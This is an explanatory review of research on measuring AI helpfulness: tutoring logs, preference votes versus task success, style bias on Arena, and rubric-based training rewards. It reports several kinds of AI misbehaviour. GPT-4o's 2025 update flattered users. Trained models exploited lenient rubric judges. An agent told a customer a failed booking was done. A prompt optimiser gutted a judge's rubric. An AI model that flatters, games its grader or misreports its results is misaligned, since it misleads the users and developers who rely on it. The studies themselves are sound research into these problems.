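Developers can look for unhelpful use in students' conversations. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 conversations (12,650 messages) from university courses. They developed six measures of behaviour, including how much students explored ideas instead of asking for solutions, how often they seemed to paste in assignments, and how concentrated their use was around deadlines.

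One measure, the Scaffolding Resistance Score, covers what students do when the tutor offers a hint or a leading question. In its basic form, it is

(demands for the answer + 0.5 × hints ignored) / hints offered.

If a tutor offers ten hints and the student engages with four, ignores two and demands the answer after the other four, the score is (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. A language model classifies each of the student's responses.

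When GPT-5 rated whole conversations for how far students were exploring ideas, it gave exactly the same rating as people only 19% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% when it rated each exchange separately. A conversation can begin with a thoughtful question and end with a demand for the answer, so one overall rating may hide the change.

Kobler and colleagues found that students mainly used AI tools to get answers, even from tutors designed for longer discussion. When the tools were optional, 59% of a semester's use fell in a single exam week. Students often pasted in assignment questions word for word when the tools were part of the course.

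The Maryland students also mostly asked for information, explanations or solutions (74% of requests), while 11% of requests were for practice or test preparation and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. In Sierra Leone, students mainly wanted direct answers in only 5% of conversations. The studies used different categories, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that a teacher's lesson plan affects what students ask for.

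The Tennessee messages show how hard it can be to judge learning from a log.

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

A pupil who types only "48" may be making as little effort as possible, or may be doing what the tutor asked. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that they can't tell which. Asking for an explanation is ambiguous too, since it may be the quickest way to understand a difficult step. Kobler and colleagues had no data on what the students had learned, so they chose the weights in their measures from their teaching experience. The measures can therefore detect answer-seeking but not how much it reduces learning.

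Satisfaction surveys are probably a worse guide. Kobler and colleagues examined ten recent papers on AI tutors and found that nine relied on such surveys and on students' own reports of learning. In a separate dataset with ratings for each response, satisfaction did not correlate with Kobler and colleagues' measures of good teaching. Following an easy explanation can feel like learning. Users of a writing assistant also gave lower ratings to help that benefited them more.

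### Teaching for the next problem

The usual remedy is to offer hints before answers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tested a model trained for teaching. The trial involved 165 pupils in five British schools, and human tutors checked each of the model's messages, editing where necessary, before the pupil saw it. After these sessions, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after sessions with a human tutor alone. The result is encouraging because it measures success on new work, but it doesn't show how well the model would teach unsupervised.

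Another trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), focused on what happens after a mistake. It included more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practising maths. The trial randomly gave some of them AI support and separately required some to get three answers right in a row before moving on. The AI support made pupils more likely to succeed on their next attempt. On a test a week later, though, the most encouraging result was a marginally significant gain, mainly on practised material, for pupils who had both the AI and the three-in-a-row rule.

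Making students wait for help isn't always best either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes. Perhaps a quick answer helps more with reading a text than with practising a skill, because a pupil can let the tutor solve an equation but still has to do the reading.

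Students can also learn to use an assistant differently. In an econometrics course at a Chilean university, encouraging students to use a course chatbot increased their reported use but didn't improve their midterm results. Before the final exam, some students received guidance on using it to learn. Their conversations became more like tutoring, and their exam results rose by 0.21 SD. This remedy is easy to apply because it requires no change to the model.

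A more ambitious approach scores the tutor on what its students can do afterwards. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and compares how much they improve on material for the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, although each AI tutor was a general model with just two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for tutoring.

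Developers could use the same kind of score as a training reward, but they would need to choose carefully how long to wait before testing the student. A reward for the student's next correct answer would be quick to collect, but a tutor could earn it with hints so detailed that the student hardly had to think. The trial with three correct answers in a row suggests that help can easily improve the next attempt without much lasting effect. A test a week later is a better target, but each result takes a week and requires a real student, or a simulated one that learns and forgets realistically.

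A tutor could also raise the average gain while helping some students much more than others. In Sierra Leone, the estimated benefit was about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who began one SD above the average, but only about 0.06 SD for a pupil who began one SD below it. A developer who rewarded only the average gain could increase it by helping the stronger pupils even more, so the developer would need to measure the gains of pupils who start behind separately.

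## Help that users prefer and help that works

User preferences are a proxy for help, and they measure it well only if people can recognise what will help them. They are quick to collect, because users can say within seconds which of two answers they prefer, while testing what students have learned takes time. They can also cover more than narrow correctness scores, since a person can react to an answer's clarity, tone and relevance as well as its accuracy. Developers already train models on such comparisons through RLHF, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

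### Votes for plans, and success with them

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. Using an interface called Planorama, 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of plans written by language models. The questions were school maths problems and multi-step trivia questions, such as where the first tsar was born. For each question, one of four models wrote two plans that differed in detail, number of steps or strategy. The plans could not give away any answers.

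Participants saw both plans and voted for the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or declared a tie. Planorama then gave them one of the two at random and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths and a Wikipedia search for trivia. The study produced 5,584 votes and 4,388 attempts.

To decide which plan in a pair had helped more, the researchers had to allow for some users being better at the task than others. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a user succeeds with a plan is

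1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of answering the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. If γ is 1, a user with a skill of 0.5 has an 82% chance of success when β is −1 and a 62% chance when β is 0. The full model also takes account of how long each correct answer took. The plan with the lower β counted as the more helpful one. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

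The table shows how often each signal picked the plan that helped users more. Random guessing would score 50%, and a tie counted as half a success.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent using the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With about 150 questions of each kind, each figure has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points, so the table can't show whether GPT-4o is a better judge than the users. It does give little reason to trust either. GPT-4o predicted the users' votes better than it predicted success, matching the votes 67% of the time in maths and 69% in trivia. All six reward models also predicted votes better than success in trivia, but only two did in maths.

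A majority vote could fail because different plans suit different people. Balepur and colleagues tested this by comparing users who happened to receive the plan they had voted for with users who received the other. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate, so people were no better at choosing for themselves than for others.

One weakness of these results is that the two plans may often have been equally good. Each plan had only about seven users, so even if two plans both worked 80% of the time, their users' success rates would differ by about 16 percentage points on average through luck, which no voter could predict. Some of the differences were probably real, since the agent's success with the trivia plans predicted the users' success better than chance. But the experiment is stronger evidence that people can't choose between two reasonable plans than that they can't tell a good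 plan from a bad one. To check attention, the researchers included some pairs with one clearly incorrect plan, and they excluded only seven people for failing this or their other checks.

### Why people chose the less helpful plan

Users tended to vote for plans with fewer and shorter steps. In trivia, they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Five simple features like these explained 12% of the variation in users' votes in maths and 14% in trivia, but almost none of the variation in how much the plans helped, although shorter trivia plans did tend to work better. The model judges nevertheless preferred trivia plans with more steps.

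Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. The preferred plan used a single search, which led one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it answered correctly. Users choosing between the plans could hardly have foreseen how the search tool would behave.

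In one maths question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets in each game, and users must find the average number of three-point baskets per game. Most users voted for a plan that works with the totals for all 15 games and divides later. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points a game, then subtracts 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or three baskets. Everyone who used this plan was right first time, compared with 30% of those who used the more popular one. The researchers think people may have chosen the more familiar method.

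Balepur and colleagues examined failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most happened because users carried out a valid step badly. A stricter check of the plans would not have solved this problem, because a program that checked only whether each step was correct would have passed them.

### Better essays from a less popular assistant

Users may also give low ratings to help that makes them work, as happened with the writing assistant mentioned in the section on tutors. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, a Microsoft paper by Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), reports that finding from an experiment with 297 American adults in October. Each participant wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on introducing hybrid work at a client company.

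For the first brief, the researchers randomly gave about half the participants an assistant that asked them to plan. After they typed a request, it showed a panel with fields for the message, the intended reader, the result they wanted, the main objective and the scope. A second panel offered choices about the analysis, the structure and the issues to cover. The assistant wrote a draft only after these two panels. The control group used the same chat window and editor without the panels, and everyone used that version for the second brief.

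| | Planning assistant first | Ordinary assistant throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.78 | 4.09 |
| Mental workload, out of 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Effect on quality, first brief | +0.29 SD | – |
| Effect on quality, second brief | +0.21 SD | – |

The modest gains in quality would move a typical writer from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile on the first brief and the 58th on the second. Participants who had used the planning assistant also wrote clearer and better-structured prompts for the second brief, which may explain why some of the benefit lasted. In a survey three days later, which only about half of the participants answered, 65% of those who had used the planning assistant could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the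 control group.

A language model gave the main quality scores. Its scores were at first sensitive to layout, and the planning group had used more headings, so Kewenig and colleagues removed the formatting and rescored the briefs. Human raters read 107 of the briefs with their formatting and gave the planning group a larger advantage than the model did on the same texts. The headings might explain some of that extra advantage, but the raters saw the biggest difference between the groups in how feasible the proposals were. The researchers did not preregister the study, but the agreement between the two kinds of rating makes the improvement fairly credible.

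The participants were not clearly wrong to rate the planning assistant lower. They spent 11 extra minutes for a small improvement, and someone with many briefs to write might reasonably prefer to save the time. They also saw only one version before rating it and couldn't tell how good their brief was. A rating given at that point can't include the benefit to the next brief, which took both groups just under 11 minutes. A developer who treated the ratings as a measure of the briefs' quality would have removed the panels and got slightly worse briefs.

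### Longer answers, more headings

Length, like headings, can sway a judge, and it is the best-documented feature that does. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in the Tülu 3 results, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They asked the model that supplies the benchmark's reference replies to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed, although its knowledge had not changed.

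Human voters show a similar tendency. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the site, analysed the effect of length, headings, lists and bold text on votes. Length had by far the largest effect. The preference for brevity in Planorama is therefore not universal. Planorama's users had to carry out the plan they were judging, which may matter, since an Arena voter can reward a long answer without using it.

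This formatting can appear before preference training. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) found headings, lists and similar features in essays by one of Meta's base models. Freeburg argues that models learn the habit from web pages and software documentation, and that later training strengthens or weakens it. As evidence, he points to differences in how often companies' models use dashes, but he did not vary the training. Users who dislike the formatting can usually switch it off. When Freeburg asked twelve models for plain prose, eleven used no headings, lists or bold text.

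### How a ranking can adjust for style

Arena calculates its rankings with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength β such that differences in strength predict the votes. LMSYS's *style control* adds a term for each feature of style. With length alone, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz))),

where z is the difference in length and γ is the effect of length on votes. The difference is proportional, so 20 tokens matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates all the strengths and γ together from many votes. It can separate them because a model's answers aren't always longer than its opponent's. The adjusted ranking then uses only the strengths.

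LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B when its answers are one unit longer on the normalised scale. Removing the effect of length lowers A's expected win rate to 54%. If the models were equally strong, A would still win 56% of the comparisons because its answers are longer.

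The adjustment changed the August 2024 ranking considerably.

| Model | Original rank | Rank after style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Dubois and colleagues made a similar correction for their automatic judge, adding a term for the difficulty of each instruction. The reference model's win rate then varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% as its answers became more detailed. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

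But a longer answer may win because it contains a useful explanation. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and can't rule this out. In the credit-card example, the better reply was also the longer one, and style control would attribute part of its advantage to length.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives an example of length correction going too far. When GPT-4 gave concise answers, human judges preferred them only 10.8% of the time. The automatic judge preferred them 16.0% of the time, but the correction raised this to 35.2%. For detailed answers, the correction lowered the automatic judge's figure from 65.8% to 54.1%, while the human figure was 61.6%. The human judges may have been swayed by length too, so it remains unclear which numbers are best. Comparing padded answers with equally long ones that contain more information would help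 to separate the effect of length from that of information.

### Flattery and two episodes from April 2025

Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify the tone of replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative replies did surprisingly well, perhaps because some users had asked a model to insult them for fun. Like longer replies, friendlier ones may also have been better in other ways.

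In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for such votes, ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed Meta had released this version to the public, but found that the public one lacked its expressive, emoji-filled replies. The site published more than 2,000 of the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers.

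Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena changed its policies and added the public version, which did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. The experimental model also fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting. The episode shows that tuning can win votes, but nobody measured which version helped people more with their work.

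On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who reported stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

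The update added an extra training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

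The final checks relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Using similar feedback for training and testing made the mistake harder to notice, because a model that had learned to please users would also do well in a trial that measured how pleased they were.

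OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it was an early assessment of several changes made together, so it didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model.

### What ranking sites do now

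Developers have long since replaced the models in both episodes, but voting has become a much bigger business. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and it still updates the style-controlled text ranking. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the published data, and an employee added it.

Arena has also moved beyond votes on a single reply. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists separate rankings for agents and web development, with new models added in October 2026. A voter who can click through a finished website has more information than one who reads a description of it, but may still not see faults in the code.

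Arena's *Interaction-as-a-Judge* describes agents that evaluate applications by operating them, and reports that this improves both the evaluation and the applications that models later produce. Planorama's agent similarly tried the plans instead of just reading them. Its success only modestly predicted people's success, so a website that an agent can use easily may still be hard for a customer to use.

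### What preferences still measure well

User preferences can reveal faults that an answer key doesn't cover, such as a condescending tone, an explanation pitched at the wrong level, a reply to a different question, or the dense prose that training on correct answers may encourage. Users are also the authority on matters of taste. If someone wants a cheerful email, their choice between two drafts is close to a direct measure of which one better meets that goal.

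Votes also respond to more than style. The economist Caoui used data from Arena to estimate how much users have gained from better models. Improvements in the models' intelligence account for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. These shares would be hard to explain if voters cared mainly about emojis and bold text. However, the estimate is based on users' choices, so it shows what they value, not whether they finished their work.

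Neither Planorama nor the Microsoft study tested the argument from tone, so the experiments do little to weaken it. The GPT-4o update does limit it, since people may enjoy being agreed with when they need a warning. The experiments don't refute the argument from relevance either. Planorama's plans all addressed the right question, so its weak results are little evidence about whether votes can catch an irrelevant answer.

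Users' ratings of clarity are more doubtful. Users can report that an answer *seems* clear, but Planorama's users could not tell which of two plans they could follow successfully. A better test would be to have them explain the answer or carry out its first step. Another option is to ask for the rating after they know how the task turned out.

People may also want something other than speed or accuracy. A user might choose a familiar method because it is easier to check, or a less demanding assistant because the brief isn't important. Balepur and colleagues criticise preference training, but they also warn that optimising only for measured success could become paternalistic, with an "eat your veggies" effect. The Planorama results also give a reason to follow preferences. Users did about equally well with either plan, so giving them the one they liked would hardly have reduced their performance.

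That argument holds only if the alternatives work about equally well. Planorama's models did not train on the votes, and a model that did could learn to write plans that attract votes but work less well.

OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, observed that a single default personality could not capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose a tone would respect their differences better than training one model on the average vote. But a user who chooses a warm, encouraging assistant hasn't asked it to approve of a dangerous decision, so a developer can offer that choice and separately test whether the assistant disagrees when it should.

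## Automatic graders and rubrics as a replacement for answer checking

Users' votes are an imperfect guide to which answer will help, but they can reveal a faulty automatic grader. Pasquali (2025), in *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge*, describes a system that scored only 55% for correctness on an automatic metric, although users preferred it more than 70% of the time. The metric compared the facts in each answer with those in a reference answer and counted any additional fact as an error, even a true one.

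Suppose a shop's reference answer about returning a coat has three facts: customers have 30 days, they must leave the tags on, and the refund goes to the original card. One reply gives only the first two. Another gives all three and adds that postage is free, that refunds take five days and that any branch will exchange the coat, all of which is true. A common formula for this kind of comparison is

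score = matches / (matches + ½ × (extras + omissions)).

The short reply scores 2/2.5, or 0.80, and the complete one scores 3/4.5, or 0.67. A customer would probably prefer the complete one.

Pasquali switched to a metric that checks whether an answer agrees with the reference, and accepts answers that contain more or less than the reference does. With this metric, the system's accuracy was 78%. This figure measures something different from the users' verdict, even though the two look closer, since a system can win 70% of its comparisons against a weak rival and still often be wrong. The new metric may also have the opposite fault. If it penalises extra claims only when they contradict the reference, a system can pad its answers without lowering its score.

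### From good help to a list of criteria

A rubric can ask for more than agreement with a reference. FrontierCode's maintainers wrote theirs by hand, but training needs thousands, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, then decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is

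r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. A short rubric for the credit-card question might grade the two replies as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Formula reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer as 62 months | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a figure the user can check on a statement | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the effect of paying more each month | 0.3 | No | Yes |
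| Avoids formulas the user may not know | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 1.0/2.9 = **0.34** | 2.9/2.9 = **1.00** |

This improves on the answer key, which gave both replies full marks. But a blank reply would score 0.31, almost as much as the formula, because it avoids unfamiliar formulas.

Averaging the scores over many questions gives a benchmark result. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this with 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians. In training, the score replaces the answer check as the reward, and RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has only one criterion.

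Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using a judge that graded its replies against rubrics, then tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. It scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge only rated replies from 1 to 10 and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, instead of adding up fixed weights. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well.

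However, GPT-4o mini graded the replies both in training and in the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading tendencies. Training on science rubrics also raised scores on a multiple-choice test by up to 7% in relative terms, a result that doesn't depend on how GPT-4o mini grades.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes maths rubrics that penalise spurious steps even when the final answer is right. A grader using such a rubric might have caught the small Gemma model's muddled count of Lily's and Amy's friends.

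### Checking content and style with code

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use no judge during training. They first have a language model extract keywords from good reference answers and write small Python programs that test a reply's style, including its length and formatting. The training reward is the average of a content score and a style score, which ordinary code can calculate.

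The content score depends on the order of the keywords. If the reference mentions "interest", "statement" and "62 months" in that order, and a reply mentions "62 months", "interest" and "statement", the longest sequence they share has two of the three keywords, for a score of 0.67. A reply that sensibly begins with the answer can therefore lose marks. The method reduces this problem by comparing each reply with up to three references and taking the best match for each key point.

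With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended replies, compared with 37.2 for training with a rubric judge and 37.3 for training with a reward model. The checks added less than 1% to the computation. A confident tone doesn't affect a Python check, but the check can pass a false sentence that contains the right keyword. Model judges graded several of the benchmarks, so the results don't show that the replies helped anyone more.

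### How models learn to satisfy the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a team that included Gunjal, later tested rubric training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models graded the same replies with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

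Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge sometimes gave full credit for partial answers, such as a reply that named a drug when the criterion also asked for its maximum dose. It also credited claims that a reply only implied, and replies that were on the right topic but never made the required point. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

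A rubric judge usually stays the same throughout training, unlike the small verifiers in the maths experiment, which were trained on each new trick. If the model finds a weakness in the judge early, it can therefore keep earning rewards by exploiting it.

The rubrics were still flawed when better judges applied them. With the medical rubrics, the panel of three judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Model judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the original model's shorter answers is more convincing.

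The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and under 9% rewarded them for being true or leaving something out. Writing down what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The plain reply would also keep its perfect score on the credit-card rubric if it ran on for another page, or if it wrongly said that missing a payment has no consequences. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more balanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

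Some benchmarks now charge for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the rule for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, as

adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000),

where s runs up to 1. Each extra 1,000 characters costs about 3 points out of 100, so KMed-31B, whose replies averaged about 4,400 characters, lost about 7 points. Developers can then tune for the penalty as well. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system, reports that replies under 2,000 characters scored worst because they dropped details the rubrics rewarded. Its developers told the system to remove filler but never drug doses or warning signs. This is good advice for a medical reply, although they arrived at it by studying the grader.

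Rubric training doesn't always make replies longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it cut the average reply from 683 to 364 tokens. According to the paper, short replies may still contain other shortcuts.

### When a failed task sounds finished

Graders of agents face a further problem, because an agent can make its work sound much better than it is. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that read a record of what an agent did and decide whether it succeeded. In one simulated airline task, the booking system returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. A judge with a generic rubric passed the attempt with high confidence.

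*Over-crediting* means passing a failed attempt, and a judge's *false-pass rate* is the share of failed attempts it passes. To lower this rate, Quinn and colleagues kept the same judge but had a language model rewrite the rubric. They showed the model attempts that the judge had graded wrongly, along with the true outcomes. The new criteria included whether the agent had verified the order and completed the request.

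| | Generic rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed customer-service tasks that the judge passed | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Failed shopping tasks that the judge passed | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 22 of 47 (46.8%) |
| Successful customer-service tasks that the judge failed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The paper says that the new rubric over-credits "roughly half as often" in customer service, but the number of over-credited attempts fell by only a third, a difference of three attempts. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). In the shopping tasks, the judge still passed almost half of the failed attempts.

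Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most, because they can put a broken agent into service while a false fail only leads to a retry. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release an agent, but the false-pass rate is useful only alongside the share of successes that the judge passes. A judge that failed every attempt would have a false-pass rate of zero, and in the customer-service test it would have been right 84% of the time, against 77% for the judge with the new rubric. An agent would also learn very little if its training reward came from a judge that rejects eight successes in ten.

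### Gaming by weights, selection and prompts

A system can exploit a grader even if nobody trains the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to raise a score: changing the model's weights, selecting the highest-scoring of several outputs, and rewriting the prompt.

Wahi illustrates them with a system that has five possible outputs, whose average quality starts at 0.31. One faulty scorer overrates two poor outputs that the system rarely produces. Another overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. The table gives the average true quality when each method is pushed as far as the example allows.

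| Method | Scorer overrates rare outputs | Scorer overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompts | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Choosing the output that the first scorer rates highest works well at first, raising average quality to 0.67 when there are 10 to choose from. With 100, the overrated outputs turn up often enough to bring average quality down to 0.29, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.10. The average score that the scorer gives the chosen outputs rises throughout.

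The prompt method does best in that column because the example limits how far a prompt can shift the system's behaviour, so the system never comes to rely on the rare outputs. The limit doesn't help when the overrated output is already common. These results are calculated for an invented system and depend on how strongly Wahi applied each method, so they don't show that prompts are safer in general.

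In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi also reports real cases from reviewing contracts and code. In one, a model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept any version that brought its ratings closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the average human rating than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software adopted the placeholder.

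In another case, a new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge approved 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Prompts have the advantage that people can read them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) set up tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a model had to criticise its own solution to a word puzzle but scored better if the grader noticed no faults. Automatically optimised prompts that led to frequent gaming of the reward often described the trick in plain words. When another model deleted those lines, gaming fell and true performance rose. Models trained on the same rewards mentioned their tricks less consistently in their reasoning. However, the researchers chose tricks that need no reasoning, and they told the deleting model which trick to look for.

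Readable changes to a prompt can also have surprising effects. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to a prompt for answering questions from documents. One model then passed a check of citations and content 9 times out of 30, down from 26.

### Keeping a second measure out of training

All of these studies rely on a second measure that the optimisation doesn't use. If both rise, the system is probably improving, but if the optimised score keeps rising while the other falls, something has gone wrong.

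In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this happening during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's replies to a separate set of HealthBench questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, Sonnet's score had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's had reached 72%.

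On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in that run, every reply reached the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The researchers look for the point where the curves start to diverge, because the size of the gap is not very informative. One judge may simply be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

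They also tried to prevent the decline by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. The table gives Sonnet's scores when they ignored about half the criteria during training.

| | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% |
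| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method slows the decline but barely changes the peak. A developer who stopped at the peak would have a better model than one who kept training with either method. Stopping there is Neth's "chill optimization", with the second judge signalling when to stop.

That signal is expensive. Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only at intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel required three frontier models at every check, so they also developed a cheaper signal. They had the model being trained write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it gave those replies with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps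 of the panel's peak score. But this signal measures progress towards meeting the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric.

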